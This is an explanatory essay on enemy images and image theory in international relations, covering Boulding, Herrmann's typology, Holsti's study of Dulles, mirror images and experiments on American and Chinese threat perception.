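# Enemy images, image theory and the US–China AI race

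## What an enemy image is and how image theory explains it

An enemy image is a stereotyped picture of another state as threatening, about equal to one's own in power and culture, and intent on unlimited hostile aims. People who hold one tend to see the rival government as a small, capable group with a single plan, and they interpret whatever it does accordingly. The term comes from political psychology, where scholars used it mostly to describe how the Cold War superpowers saw each other. *The cost of dehumanization* (Ghosn and Bayram, 2025) still uses it similarly, for politicians' portrayals of their country's traditional adversaries as hostile and threatening.

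The main difficulty in studying enemy images is that some states are hostile, powerful and well organised, so a person who believes this about one of them may be right. Likewise, Americans and Chinese who describe each other as rivals in an AI race could be repeating a stereotype or reporting a danger. Image theory explains fairly well how enemy images form and which policies they lead people to favour, but it is much less help in deciding when the images are false, which requires separate tests.

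### Boulding's idea of the image

The economist Kenneth Boulding supplied the starting idea for image theory in his book *The Image* (1956). Alshamy and Coyne explain in *Kenneth Boulding* (2023) that he wrote it against behaviourism, the school of psychology that treated behaviour as a response to outside stimuli. Boulding put the image between the stimulus and the response. A person's image is everything they believe, feel and value about the world and their place in it. Boulding held that people act on their image, and that the meaning of a message is the change it makes in the recipient's image. One missile test can therefore mean different things to two governments, and nothing to an observer whose image it doesn't change.

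In *National Images and International Systems*, first given as a talk to American psychologists in 1958, Boulding (1959) argued that the people who decide a nation's policy respond to their image of a situation and never directly to the facts. The image is built from past messages and has a structure, so each new message has to fit among the old ones. Most messages change it little, but occasionally one hits a vital part and changes the structure of the whole image. Boulding's examples include the German invasion of Belgium in 1914, Pearl Harbor and Sputnik. Enemy images are therefore durable but not permanent. In under twenty years, his American readers had seen Germany and Japan go from enemies to valued allies, and Russia from wartime ally to the great enemy.

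In the 1956 book Boulding insisted that only individuals have images and organisations never do. In the 1959 paper he used "a nation's image" as shorthand for the images of many people, whom he sorted into the powerful and the ordinary. He thought that in old, established nations the national image comes more from ordinary people than from the powerful. It is a "folk image" that children learn at home and that schools and propaganda only reinforce, and leaders hold it because they grew up in the same country. In new nations leaders more often try to impose an image, and Boulding expected imposed images to be fragile. He offered no data for these claims. If he was right, secret intelligence does less than one might hope to free a minister from the folk image, because the minister fits the intelligence into that image too.

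Boulding also noticed that although feelings between states tend to become mutual, most nations believe their enemies are more hostile to them than they are to their enemies. Each pictures itself as surrounded by hostile neighbours towards whom it has "only the nicest and friendliest of intentions". When two rivals each see themselves as peaceful and the other as aggressive, the pattern is a mirror image. The two pictures contradict each other, so at least one side must be wrong about something. The other may be right, but the pattern alone can't show which is which.

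### Perceived hostility and the arms race

The lopsidedness matters because of its effects over time. Lewis Richardson, a British scientist, had modelled arms races with a pair of equations in which how fast one nation's hostility changes depends on how hostile the other nation is. Given both nations' starting levels, the equations determine every later level. Boulding kept the form of these equations but had each nation react to the hostility it perceives. In a footnote, he also gave a step-by-step version that calculates the next period's hostility from the present period's.

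A simplified example with invented numbers shows how overestimating the other side's hostility can cause escalation. Two states each start with a hostility of 10 and respond with 0.8 times the hostility they perceive in the other. Neither wants to escalate, and each intends to return less hostility than it receives. If both perceive correctly, hostility falls to 8, then to 6.4, and continues toward zero. If each overestimates the other's hostility by half, 10 looks like 15, and each responds with 12. In the next round, 12 looks like 18, and each responds with 14.4. Hostility grows whenever the response rate multiplied by the factor by which each state overestimates the other is above 1, and here it is 1.2 (0.8 × 1.5). With a response rate of 0.8, an overestimate of more than 25% is enough to cause escalation.

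If only one state overestimates the other's hostility, it responds with 1.2 times the other's last level, while the accurate state responds with 0.8 times. Over two rounds, hostility is multiplied by 0.96, so a level of 10 falls to 9.6 and the conflict slowly fades. One government that sees the other accurately can be enough to stop the spiral, as long as the other government overestimates by less than about 56 percent.

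Evidence that a rival is hostile today does not settle whether the first judgment of it was sound, because a mistaken belief in its hostility can help make it hostile. At the start, each state wrongly believes the other's hostility to be 15, but by the third round the true figure is 17.3. An analyst who arrived then would find a very hostile rival and might conclude that the early alarm had been too mild. Boulding knew the problem and quoted the American diplomat George Kennan, who had observed that a man who keeps treating the world as his enemy will eventually be right. Boulding's own made-up table of five nations includes a "paranoid" one whose hostility towards the others totals 8 points and which receives 13 in return. By his measure, it accounts for more than all of the system's net hostility, since friendliness among the others offsets part of it.

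An arms race can also start without misjudgment. In a security dilemma, the steps one state takes to defend itself look threatening to another, which then arms in response. A missile looks much the same whether it is meant for defense or attack, so a careful government that cannot check its purpose may decide to match it. Alshamy and Coyne connect this to Boulding's case against deterrence, which is that each side's spending pushes the other to spend and neither ends up safer. An enemy image removes the uncertainty, because whoever holds one is already sure that the missile's purpose is hostile.

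Boulding went further in *Stable Peace* (1978), observing that most societies that prepare for war seem to get it. This is weak evidence that preparation causes war, because a country with a dangerous neighbour has good reason to prepare and is also more likely to have to fight.

### Herrmann's theory of images

Boulding described nations' images of each other along several dimensions, including hostility and strength, but said little about which images people form and why. The political scientist Richard Herrmann and his colleagues took up that question after the Cold War. In *Beyond the Enemy Image and Spiral Model*, Herrmann and Fischerkeller (1995) argued that psychological research relied too heavily on Cold War notions such as the enemy image. They proposed four more images, tied each to a set of strategic behaviours, and tried the theory out on relations across the Persian Gulf. In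 *Images in International Relations*, Herrmann, Voss and colleagues (1997) then developed the theory's psychology and tested it by experiment.

Image theory starts from three judgments that observers make about another state. They judge whether it is a threat, an opportunity to exploit or a partner for mutual gain; whether it is stronger than their own state, weaker or about equal; and whether its culture is superior, similar or inferior. The cultural ranking is the observer's own and often prejudiced, but the theory includes it because people expect a state's norms to limit what it will do.

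Together the answers call up an image and the feelings that come with it, which for the enemy image include anger, fear, distrust and a grudging respect. The image then works as a schema, a set of linked beliefs in which one part calls up the others and guides how people read new information. Youngblood, in a University of Kansas thesis from about 2011, explains that people cannot take in everything that reaches them, so they sort new information into a cluster of beliefs they already have and fill the gaps from it. Someone who has learned only that a country is strong and threatening will also assume that a few people run it, that they work to a plan and that their aims have no limit. *National images as integrated schemas* (Castano, Bonacossa and Gries, 2016) likewise describes national images as wholes that resemble schemas or stereotypes. Finally, people favour the policy that fits both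 the image and the feelings.

The table lists the five images from the mid-1990s theory and the later barbarian image, following Youngblood's summary. Power and culture are relative to the observer's own state.

| Image | Threat or opportunity | Power | Culture | Policy it favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enemy | High threat | Equal | Equal | Contain it and guard against it |
| Ally | Chance of mutual gain | Equal | Equal | Cooperate and agree a common strategy |
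| Colony | High opportunity to exploit | Inferior | Inferior | Control, direct and exploit it |
| Degenerate | Moderate to high opportunity | Equal or superior | Inferior, weak-willed | Challenge it and take risks |
| Imperialist | High threat | Superior | Superior | Submit, or revolt when possible |
| Barbarian | High threat | Superior | Inferior | Look for allies and build up power |

One table entry for the degenerate image is in doubt, because Youngblood's table gives "challenge" and "take risks" while the text of the thesis gives deterrence and alliance-building. Challenging and taking risks fit the theory better, since a government that sees an opening and a weak-willed opponent has little to deter. Youngblood's example, taken from a textbook by Martha Cottam and colleagues, is Saddam Hussein's view of the United States before the 2003 invasion. It also shows that contempt for an opponent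 can distort an image as badly as fear can.

*Image Theory, Social Identity, and Social Dominance* (Alexander, Levin and Henry, 2005) provides evidence for the barbarian image from a study of Lebanese views of the United States. Respondents could see America as superior in power, inferior in culture and opposed in its goals. Later writers added a rogue image, for a weak outlaw state that the observer wants to crush.

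The enemy and the ally in the first two rows have the same power and the same culture, so the choice of policy, from alliance to containment, depends on how their intentions are judged. Analysts can count evidence of power but mostly have to infer intentions, so the most consequential judgment is also the one that stereotypes can influence most.

The theory also has gaps. Three judgments with three possible answers each make 27 combinations, and only six or seven of them have names. A rival that is somewhat weaker, culturally similar and both a threat and a trading partner fits none of them. The theory's defenders can reply that these are ideal types and that people under pressure use the nearest one. That is plausible for a schema, but it makes the theory harder to refute, because a researcher can choose the nearest type after seeing what the government did.

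### Why enemy images last

Boulding thought that people with a wrong image meet disappointments and may revise it until it roughly matches the truth. Enemy images are unusually resistant to such revision, partly because a schema affects which facts people notice and later recall. People also bend new facts to fit the schema more often than they change the schema to fit the facts. A review of Robert Jervis's *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* in The Cove, an Australian Army site, lists similar faults among decision-makers, including closing questions too early and being reluctant to reorganise the evidence around a new image. It cites the British planners of 1915 who sent a fleet to force the Dardanelles, assuming that its arrival at Constantinople would set off a revolution and defeat the Turks.

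An enemy image affects how people explain a rival's acts as much as which acts they notice. People who hold one attribute the rival's hostile acts to its character and its friendly acts to circumstance. For example, they take a rise in its military budget as a sign of its true nature and a cut as a sign that it has run out of money. Either explanation may be correct in a given year, but someone who always explains the rival's acts this way counts only the hostile ones as evidence of its character.

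The most extreme enemy image is the inherent bad faith model, a belief that even a rival's friendly acts are signs of weakness or trickery. Ole Holsti's *The belief system and national images* (1962), which built on Boulding and studied the US Secretary of State John Foster Dulles, is the standard source. Someone who holds this belief sees a concession either as weakness, which means pressure is working and should continue, or as a trick, which is a reason to stay on guard, so nothing the rival does can improve its standing. Crises make this worse, because people under threat rely more on stereotypes and misreadings do the most harm in a crisis.

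### Telling a stereotype from a sound judgment

An obvious objection is that some rivals do mean harm, and that talk of "images" treats a real danger as a problem in the observer's head. Boulding partly answered this by separating real incompatibility, where two nations want futures that cannot both happen (both claim the same territory, for example), from illusory incompatibility, where some arrangement would satisfy both but their reactions to each other keep increasing hostility. He thought real conflicts were harder to resolve, but that they too depend on what nations want, which can change. The distinction is useful, but applying it requires already knowing what the rival wants, which is the point in dispute.

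It is easier to examine a person's belief about a rival than to establish what the rival is like. The tests below concern how the person reasons, and their results do not settle what the rival is like. Someone in 1939 with a crude stereotype of Nazi Germany would have been right about the danger, and a careful judgment can be mistaken.

The first test is whether an analyst reads opposite actions the same way. The review in The Cove points to Bayes' rule, the standard method for combining new evidence with a prior belief, and the rule makes this test exact. In another example with invented numbers, an analyst thinks it 80 percent likely that a rival plans aggression, and the rival will either build up its forces on a border or withdraw them. The analyst thinks an aggressor would be 70 percent likely to build up, and a state with no such plans 40 percent likely. A build-up should then raise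 the 80 percent to 87.5, and a withdrawal should lower it to about 67. An analyst who becomes more alarmed in both cases has made a mistake in arithmetic, because if an aggressor is more likely to build up, it must be less likely to withdraw. The analyst can legitimately suspect a trick, and that suspicion can make the drop very small, but it can't turn the drop into a rise unless the withdrawal comes with some further fact, such as missiles moving in as the troops move out.

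Another test is whether contrary evidence ever changes the belief. Evidence that is harder to fake should change it more, so scrapping weapons ought to count for more than a speech about peace. The most practical way to check is to ask people beforehand what would change their minds and then see whether it does. The test is seriously limited when the rival really is hostile, because such a rival may supply very little contrary evidence. A stubborn observer and a careful one can then look alike for years, until the rival does something unexpected.

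The remaining test is whether the observer treats the rival as a single actor with a single motive. In the usual description, a small elite runs an enemy state, while an ally has many decision-makers. An observer can soundly judge a state dangerous and still allow that its generals and ministries may disagree, and that fear or prestige may motivate it alongside ambition. Some governments are tightly centralised, so a claim of unity may be correct, but it needs its own evidence. An analyst who attributes their own government's contradictory moves to infighting and the rival's to cunning is applying a double standard, unless they have a reason for the difference other than the rivalry itself.

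## Evidence from leaders' statements, historical cases and surveys

Researchers who study real leaders and publics can measure how strongly someone holds an image and what other beliefs go with it, but they cannot give the same person a different image and see what changes. They therefore have strong evidence on whether enemy images exist but weak evidence on what the images cause.

### Dulles and the Soviet Union

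Ole Holsti's *The belief system and national images* examines 434 speeches, press conferences and congressional testimonies by US Secretary of State John Foster Dulles from 1953 to 1959. Holsti picked out 3,584 assertions that judged the Soviet Union. Of these, 2,246 rated Soviet policy as friendly or hostile, 732 rated Soviet capabilities as strong or weak, 290 rated Soviet policy as succeeding or failing, and 316 rated the country in general as good or bad. He then checked which ratings rose and fell together over time.

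When Dulles described Soviet policy as less hostile, he also tended to describe the Soviet Union as weaker and less successful. Over six-month periods, both correlations were above 0.7, where 1 is a perfect correlation. His general rating of the country was almost unrelated to its policy, with a correlation of about 0.03. Holsti concluded that Dulles attributed better Soviet behaviour to necessity rather than better intentions, an example of the inherent bad faith model. When Moscow announced in May 1956 that it would cut its forces by 1.2 million men, for example, Dulles suggested that the men might go into making nuclear weapons.

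The numbers are weaker evidence against Dulles than they seem. A failing state may really behave better because it has to, and Dulles had a point about the troop cut, since the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev did want the labour and was coming to rely on nuclear weapons. The near-zero correlation could also arise without bias, because someone who thinks a one-party dictatorship is bad has no reason to think it good in the months when its foreign policy is mild. The data are also thin, with 316 general ratings spread over about a dozen half-years, or roughly 26 for each.

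The Austrian treaty of 1955 is better evidence against Dulles because his government had said beforehand what would show Soviet sincerity. In April 1953, President Eisenhower said one way to do so was to sign a treaty restoring Austria's independence. The Soviets signed two years later and withdrew their troops, but Dulles credited Western firmness. Firmness may well have helped, but a government can't test another's intentions by asking for a deed if it then attributes that deed to pressure.

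Ullrich's *American Perceptions of Destalinisation* finds that Eisenhower and Dulles did alter their perceptions of the Soviet Union and its ideology, but not until 1956, despite the years of change that followed Stalin's death in 1953. Dulles was therefore slow to revise his image of the Soviet Union rather than unable to.

Public statements are also an imperfect guide to belief, because a Secretary of State speaks partly to hold allies together and to get money from Congress. Historians now have more private records. *Crisis prevention and the Austrian State Treaty* (1987) draws on minutes of the National Security Council and notes of Dulles's telephone calls. The article also points to a bias in the case literature. Scholars had written a great deal about how the superpowers managed crises and little about how they avoided them, partly because Cold War suspicion made it unthinkable that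 the two had common interests. Anyone who learns about a rivalry mainly from studies of its crises will see the rival at its most threatening.

### What Bronfenbrenner heard

The evidence on Dulles covers only one man on the American side. Urie Bronfenbrenner, a Moscow-born psychologist at Cornell University who spoke Russian, visited the Soviet Union in the summer of 1960 and talked to ordinary people without an interpreter. He published his impressions the next year in *The Mirror Image in Soviet-American Relations*. The Soviet citizens he met made the same five complaints about the United States that he had heard Americans make about the Soviet Union. They told him that the Americans were the aggressors, that the American government exploited and deceived its people, that most Americans did not really support it, that it could not be trusted and that its policy verged on madness.

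Bronfenbrenner gathered his evidence through conversation, with no sample and no fixed questions. The State Department later gathered Soviet opinion in much the same way, from visitors who chatted with American guides at a travelling exhibition. According to its report, visitors were sometimes less than candid, the atmosphere was often tense, and the people who approached a guide were often more politically active than the typical visitor. Bronfenbrenner's evidence has the same problems. A Soviet citizen talking to an American stranger in 1960 had good reason to repeat the official line, so some of the symmetry he found may have been between American opinion and what Soviet newspapers printed, rather than what Soviet citizens believed. He had made nine visits by the time he published *Two Worlds of Childhood*, his book comparing how the two countries raised children, according to Time magazine,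 but his 1961 report was based on his early experience of the country.

Even a perfect record of what people believed would not show whether their accusations were true, so each accusation would still have to be checked separately. The claim that the people did not really support their government, for example, was easier to test in the United States than in the Soviet Union, because Americans could vote their government out and Soviet citizens could not.

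### The Persian Gulf, 1977 to 1990

The Cold War is a poor test of the enemy image because the concept describes exactly that situation, two hostile states of roughly equal power. Herrmann and Fischerkeller therefore applied their five images to pairs of states with interests in the Persian Gulf between 1977 and 1990, a period that included the Iranian revolution, the Iran–Iraq War and Iraq's invasion of Kuwait. They concluded that the larger set of images helps explain otherwise puzzling behaviour.

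Two historical cases fit other images better than the enemy image. In September 1980 Iraq invaded Iran, a larger country whose revolution had thrown its army into disorder. The degenerate image fits this invasion better because people who hold it see a strong but weak-willed opponent and take risks, whereas people who hold an enemy image favour containment. Revolutionary Iran confronted the United States, which was vastly stronger. This fits the imperialist image, in which a weaker people revolts against a domineering power when it gets the chance, rather than the enemy image, in which a state balances against an equal.

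Historical cases test image theory only if the researcher infers leaders' image of the other country from their statements before looking at their actions. Other explanations also remain possible. Saddam Hussein may have judged correctly that Iran's army was in poor shape but misjudged how long the advantage would last, and he could have done both without holding a stereotype of Iran.

Tetlock (1998), in *Social Psychology and World Politics*, explains why cases like these rarely settle an argument. Nobody can rerun 1980 with Saddam holding a different image, so any claim about what his image caused rests on a guess about what would have happened without it. Big events also have too many plausible causes. For the First World War, scholars have blamed the Kaiser's insecurity, the strain of the crisis on decision-makers, military plans that rewarded attacking first, the growth of German power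 and a driver's wrong turn in Sarajevo.

Tetlock's remedy includes "turnabout" thought experiments, in which researchers ask whether they would accept the same evidence for a politically opposite claim. These are useful in research on enemy images. A scholar who thinks Dulles distorted the facts when he explained away a Soviet troop cut should say the same of a Soviet official who explained away an American one. If the scholar would call that official prudent instead, the scholar is judging the two cases by their politics.

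### Surveys of images and policy views

Surveys avoid relying on a single case by asking many people. In *Public Images of the Soviet Union* (1990), Jon Hurwitz and Mark Peffley found that Americans with a more hostile image of the Soviet Union also favoured tougher policies towards it. Image theory predicts this, but so do other accounts.

The image may lead people to the policy, as the theory holds. Or people may start with the policy, perhaps because their party supports it or their job depends on the defence budget, and then adopt a picture of the rival that justifies it. Real Soviet hostility may also produce both the image and the policy view. This third explanation works differently for a survey than for Dulles. Soviet policy changed between 1953 and 1959, which could have moved all of Dulles's ratings at once. In a survey taken at one moment, every respondent faces the same Soviet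 Union, so its conduct cannot by itself explain why one American is more hawkish than another. But respondents can differ in how much they know about that conduct and how heavily they weigh it. A respondent who had followed the Soviet war in Afghanistan closely might have had a darker image and tougher views for the same good reason.

Alexander and colleagues surveyed 145 people in Lebanon to find out more specifically which hostile image they held of the United States. Participants were more likely to see it as a barbarian, stronger but culturally inferior, than as an enemy of equal standing. This supports image theory, because the older notion of a single enemy image could not have predicted the difference. The support is fairly weak, however, because the United States is much more powerful than Lebanon. That part of the barbarian image is accurate, and only the low ranking of American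 culture looks like a stereotype. Even a random sample of 145 people would have a margin of error of about eight percentage points on a yes-or-no question.

A deeper problem is that people may not hold these images as distinct wholes. The enemy, barbarian and imperialist images all describe a threatening state, so someone who merely dislikes the United States might agree with statements written for all three. If that happens often, the questionnaire is measuring general dislike rather than three separate images. Rezarta Bilali's *Assessing the Internal Validity of Image Theory in the Context of Turkey–U.S. Relations* (2010) examines whether the theory's parts fit together. Turkey is a difficult test case because it is a treaty ally of the United States, but its public was sharply critical of American policy after the 2003 invasion of Iraq. A Turkish respondent could therefore reasonably have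 endorsed parts of several images.

### Whether leaders need an enemy

A stronger version of the idea that policy requires an enemy image is that people need an enemy and will find another if they lose the one they have. The Soviet collapse provided a rare chance to test this. *Do People Need Foreign Enemies?* (1999), by Shoon Murray and Jason Meyers, compared American leaders' beliefs before and after the collapse and found little sign that they had looked for a new enemy. Because the rival disappeared, this comparison is closer to an experiment than anything in the Dulles study.

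The absence of substitute enemies in the early 1990s counts against a general need for enemies, though image theory would also have predicted it. In the theory, an enemy is a rival of about equal power, and the United States had none at the time. Leaders who badly wanted a new enemy would have struggled to find a convincing one. China today is a much more plausible candidate than any state was in 1992, so the earlier absence is weak evidence about what American leaders would do now.

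### The Damocles delusion

More than a quarter of all US military interventions took place after the Cold War, when the country had no enemy and was stronger relative to others than it had ever been. Pomeroy (2025), in *The Damocles Delusion*, cites this figure to support the claim that feeling powerful makes people see more threats, whereas international relations scholars usually assume that strength brings safety. Pomeroy argues that power makes people rely more on gut feelings, prior beliefs and stereotypes, including enemy images, and that these habits raise perceived threat. He uses "inflation" to mean threat perception above what standard theories expect, and leaves open whether the extra worry is a mistake.

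His main evidence comes from experiments. In July 2021, 880 adults in Beijing imagined leading a country whose neighbour would have a nuclear bomb within six months. Everyone read that there was a 10 percent chance of the neighbour eventually using its weapons against their country. Half read that their country was much more powerful than the neighbour and that a strike on the neighbour's nuclear sites had a 90 percent chance of success. The others read that the two countries were similar in power and that a strike had a 10 percent chance of success. The powerful group rated the threat about a quarter point higher on a scale from 0 to 10. The effect was larger among people who already believed other countries often have aggressive intentions towards China.

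The powerful leader's group reported slightly more fear than the equal leader's group. The difference is only a quarter of a point, but its direction is odd because the powerful leader has far less to fear. If a successful strike removes the danger and a failed one leaves it unchanged, the powerful leader can cut the risk of attack from 10 percent to 1 percent, while the equal leader can only cut it to 9 percent.

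A larger version with 1,434 American adults in May 2024 added a third group, who were much weaker than the neighbour and had a 5 percent chance of a successful strike. The powerful group was more inclined than this group to believe that the neighbour had aggressive intentions, by 0.24 points on a seven-point scale. It also supported attacking more, by a much larger 1.21 points on a ten-point scale.

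That gap suggests another explanation, that people who like the odds of an attack talk themselves into seeing a threat that would justify it. Pomeroy prefers to explain the results by intuition, which accounts for the whole effect on perceived aggression in a statistical analysis. But one of his three signs of intuitive thinking is agreement that risky military action now would be better than possible losses later. Someone with a 90 percent chance of success has a much better reason to agree than someone with a 5 percent chance, and could reach that view through careful thought. His experiment on time pressure provides clearer evidence. Americans who had to answer quickly about a future Taiwan crisis were more likely to see China as a serious threat with aggressive intentions. This links hurried judgment to perceived threat, but the experiment did not test the effect of power.

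The other two studies are correlational and concern real elites. In a 2020 survey of 245 members of the Russian elite, those who thought Russian power had grown also saw more threat from the United States, NATO and Ukraine. A one-unit rise in perceived power was associated with about double the odds of calling the United States a threat. Pomeroy controlled for membership of the ruling party, but people outside the party can also absorb the official story that Russia is rising and surrounded by enemies, which would produce the same correlation. It is also hard to identify a stereotype from a survey answer. For the Ukraine question, respondents rated how friendly or hostile Ukraine was towards Russia, six years after Russia had annexed Crimea. "Hostile" was a reasonable answer, in large part because of Russia's own conduct.

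For the United States, Pomeroy analysed 300 volumes of official Cold War documents, more than 142 million words, with a method that places words closer together when they appear in similar contexts. Words for a Soviet, Chinese or Viet Cong threat lay closer to words for American strength than to words for American weakness. One striking example is a 1962 memorandum to President Kennedy, which described the Soviet Union as militarily inferior in almost any outbreak of war and then listed growing Soviet dangers. But the method has trouble distinguishing "we are strong" from "we must be strong", which officials often say when they fear a rival. Pomeroy acknowledges that officials also exaggerate threats to win budgets.

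Some earlier experiments had different results from his. He reports that Rousseau and Garcia-Retamero found that people on the stronger side perceived less military threat, and that Tomz and Weeks found that the military balance did not affect support for attacking.

If Pomeroy is right, image theory needs some revision. The theory treats threat and relative power as separate judgments, and it tends to pair a weaker state with opportunity. In his experiments, being stronger raised perceived threat, so judgments of power appear to alter judgments of threat. The rogue image, a later addition to the theory, fits his powerful respondents' perceptions well. The enemy image fits less well, because the largest effects came from people facing a much weaker neighbour. He measured perceived threat and intentions but did not ask whether respondents saw the neighbour as unified, capable or culturally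 similar.

This matters because he uses the results to warn that building up American power relative to China is likely to make Americans feel more threatened by China. The experiments support a modest version of that claim for imaginary neighbours that are far weaker. China is much closer to an equal, and the American experiment on rising power asked only about security threats in general. In that experiment, people who read that American power had grown over the past decade were more likely to say the country faced many security threats than people who read that it had declined.

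## Evidence from experiments

Unlike the Dulles study and the surveys, experiments can give similar people different descriptions of the same country and test whether their policy preferences change. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in party, knowledge and temperament, so a clear difference in their answers comes from the description. However, the crisis is usually invented, and participants usually respond to it in a questionnaire.

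### Whether the parts of an image go together

In 1997 Herrmann and colleagues tested whether the enemy, ally, colony and degenerate images work as schemas, in which each part brings the others to mind. They checked whether the parts of each image were related, whether the whole image changed how people interpreted new information, and whether people's policy choices followed from their beliefs and feelings together.

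Three of the four images were coherent schemas, even among people with no experience of analysing foreign policy. For the enemy image, beliefs and feelings together predicted the policy people chose. These results count against the suspicion that image questionnaires measure only general dislike. But the enemy image was the only one of the four that describes a dangerous state, so the experiment could not show whether people distinguish it from the barbarian and imperialist images, the distinction on which the survey evidence was weakest.

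*Images and policy preferences* (1997) reports an experiment that directly varied people's image of an opponent. Participants read material suggesting either a hostile or a friendlier history with the other side, then took part in a simulated international conflict. Those given the hostile history formed more negative attitudes towards their opponents and chose more conflictual policies. So images affect policy choices, at least in a simulation. The effect is not necessarily a bias, because a record of hostility is relevant evidence about what a rival will do next.

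Improving an image may not be enough to change policy, though. *Cooperation in an objective conflict of interest?* (1997) reports another simulation, in which contact with the other side improved participants' image of it but did not change their policy preferences, either individually or in decision-making groups. Boulding's distinction between real and illusory incompatibility would account for this, since two sides that really want the same territory can come to like each other and still both want it.

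### Dehumanizing language and later cooperation

Dehumanization goes further than an enemy image because it denies that the people on the other side are fully human. The two often appear together but don't have to. Ghosn and Bayram give the example of Britain and Argentina, which fought over the Falkland Islands in 1982 and regarded each other as enemies, though neither government dehumanized the other.

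Ghosn and Bayram ran their own experiment to test what happens when a politician uses such language and later needs the adversary's help. In October and November 2018 they recruited a nationally representative sample of 1,000 Americans, 908 of whom they included in the main analysis. All participants read real figures about attacks by the terrorist group ISIS and an invented news item in which the country's top general and the director of the CIA called for cooperation with Iran against it. They then read about a fictional Senator Ramsey, who had opposed working with Iran but changed his mind after a briefing. Half read that Ramsey had earlier called Iran's rulers a "messianic apocalyptic cult" and compared dealing with them to dealing with the devil, while the other half read that he had simply ruled out cooperation under any circumstances. Ghosn and Bayram also varied whether he was a Republican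 or a Democrat.

When Ramsey was a Republican, the harsh language lowered average support for cooperation from 2.85 to 2.45 on a four-point scale. The estimated chance that a respondent strongly supported cooperation fell from 20 to 9 percent, and the chance of strong opposition rose from 7 to 16 percent. When he was a Democrat, the chance of strong support fell by only about 4 percentage points. In a rough calculation from the published estimates, the effect for a Democrat is just short of statistical significance at the usual threshold, while the difference between the parties is just significant. The evidence is therefore much stronger for Republicans than for politicians in general. Ghosn and Bayram expected such a difference because they thought voters see Republicans as guardians of national security and take their warnings more seriously.

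The experiment does not show how much of the effect came from dehumanization itself. Ramsey's harsh statement also accused Iran of planning to take over the Middle East, and such a claim of unlimited aims is part of the ordinary enemy image. Separating the two would require another group of respondents who read that accusation without the references to a cult and the devil. Fear of ISIS had no detectable effect on willingness to work with Iran, which is surprising because a shared enemy is supposed to bring rivals together.

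### How Americans and Chinese read each other's moves

A double standard is easiest to detect when the same act is attributed to different actors. Ghosn and Bayram recount a 1990 study by Stillinger and colleagues in which Americans liked a disarmament plan better when they believed it was Ronald Reagan's than when they believed it was Mikhail Gorbachev's. Some of that caution is reasonable, since a rival is unlikely to propose a plan that hurts itself. But a plan can benefit both sides, and people who can read its terms have less need to judge it by its author.

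*Perspective Taking and Security Dilemma Thinking* (Kertzer, Brutger and Quek, 2024) reports parallel experiments, conducted in 2016, that put matching questions to the American and Chinese publics. One scenario was set in the South China Sea and the other in Hawaii, according to *Perceiving a Competitor* (Abbe, 2026), a US Army War College monograph. In both countries, respondents attributed their own side's actions to defensive motives and the other side's to offensive ones. This is the same mirror image that Bronfenbrenner described from his conversations with strangers.

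Chinese respondents viewed American intentions far more negatively than Americans viewed Chinese ones. Part of that gap may have reflected the facts, because in 2016 American warships and aircraft operated off China's coast much more often than Chinese ones did off America's. The experiment measured how each public explained the moves but included no independent record of what either government intended.

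Some respondents first had to consider how the other side saw the situation. Scholars of international relations have often recommended this exercise, called perspective taking, as a way out of the security dilemma. It worked roughly as hoped among Americans, who became more willing to answer a de-escalation with one of their own. But it made Chinese respondents more inclined to escalate after the United States had de-escalated. Kertzer, Brutger and Quek concluded that scholars had overstated the calming effect of perspective taking, which can backfire when people feel that their identity or goals are under threat.

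Abbe offers two explanations for the Chinese respondents' reaction, and they are hard to reconcile. One is that the respondents saw the American retreat as weakness. The other is that perspective taking strengthened their existing tendency to read American actions as signs of resolve, or willingness to stand firm, rather than signs of trust. Respondents who see weakness escalate because they have something to gain, which in image theory is closer to the degenerate image than to the enemy image, whereas those who see resolve escalate out of fear. The difference matters because a further American concession might reassure the frightened respondents but would encourage the opportunistic ones.

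Chinese public opinion on concessions also depended on the circumstances. *Can China Back Down?* (Quek and Johnston, 2018) reports a 2015 experiment in which Chinese citizens judged a leader who made concessions in a territorial dispute. Approval rose above the baseline when the leader appealed to China's peaceful identity, accepted United Nations mediation or pointed to what conflict would cost the country's development. It fell below the baseline when the leader yielded to American military threats. An American official who holds the inherent bad faith model believes that only pressure works, and so would choose threats, the one approach in the study that made it harder for a Chinese leader to concede.

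The 2016 data are old, and American opinion of China has worsened considerably since. For *How Intractable is Security Dilemma Thinking?*, Bell and Quek (2025) ran parallel experiments in both countries in early 2020 and again in mid-2023. They prompted respondents to think about four things that theorists expect to calm a rivalry: that defensive weapons can be told apart from offensive ones, that the two economies depend on each other, that both countries have nuclear weapons, and that each side's fear increases the other's. None of the four readily reduced the sense of threat. This is discouraging, but a reminder is a weak treatment, since most people who follow the news already know that both countries have nuclear weapons and trade with each other.

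### Why perspective taking can backfire

Abbe describes a paradox in competition, where the biases that distort people's view of a rival get stronger as an accurate view becomes more important. American negotiators, for example, often assume that any gain for the other side is a loss for them. Negotiators who assume this judge the other side's interests less accurately, ask fewer questions about those interests and overestimate how well they understand the issues. If they are asked to imagine the rival's thoughts, they mostly form a more vivid picture of someone trying to beat them.

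In one experiment Abbe reviews, students in China's Zhejiang province played a game in which they could send money to a partner. Being told to take the partner's perspective made them send more when the game was cooperative and less when it was competitive. In research by Jason Pierce and colleagues, people who took a competitor's perspective became more willing to lie to that competitor. They expected the competitor to act selfishly and felt entitled to protect themselves. A competitor who was lied to would then have good reason to distrust them.

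This account also fits a more hopeful result. In *Perspective Taking Through Partisan Eyes*, Casler and Groves studied American support for international agreements, such as a treaty on carbon emissions, where both countries stand to gain, rather than a naval confrontation. Perspective taking moved Independents and moderate Republicans towards cooperation, although it had no effect on most respondents.

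Abbe's evidence on competition includes some encouraging results. In a Canadian simulation of an arms race, pairs in which both players tended to take the other's perspective had more peaceful outcomes and larger joint gains. Pairs high in empathy, meaning that they shared or cared about the other's feelings, had fewer peaceful outcomes. These are correlations between people's habits and their results, so they are weaker evidence than experiments that randomly assign people to take the other side's perspective. But they suggest that perspective taking is most dangerous when only one side does it, or does it badly.

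People often misjudge why others find something dangerous. *Effort versus accuracy* (Landau-Wells, 2024) tested this in an experiment with 839 participants in the United States. Half rated nine kinds of possible harm, such as physical injury and financial loss, to show why they themselves found either climate change or illegal immigration dangerous. The other half guessed how people worried about the issue would answer. Landau-Wells counted a guess as accurate if it fell within the range of answers that worried people had plausibly given, and compared the results with random guessing.

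Participants who also thought the issue dangerous did better than chance. Those who did not were accurate less often than random guessing, although their wrong answers were closer to the truth than random wrong answers. They were evidently trying, but had the wrong person in mind. Thinking about the worried people's emotions first did not help, and sharing their party or ideology mattered less than sharing their sense of danger.

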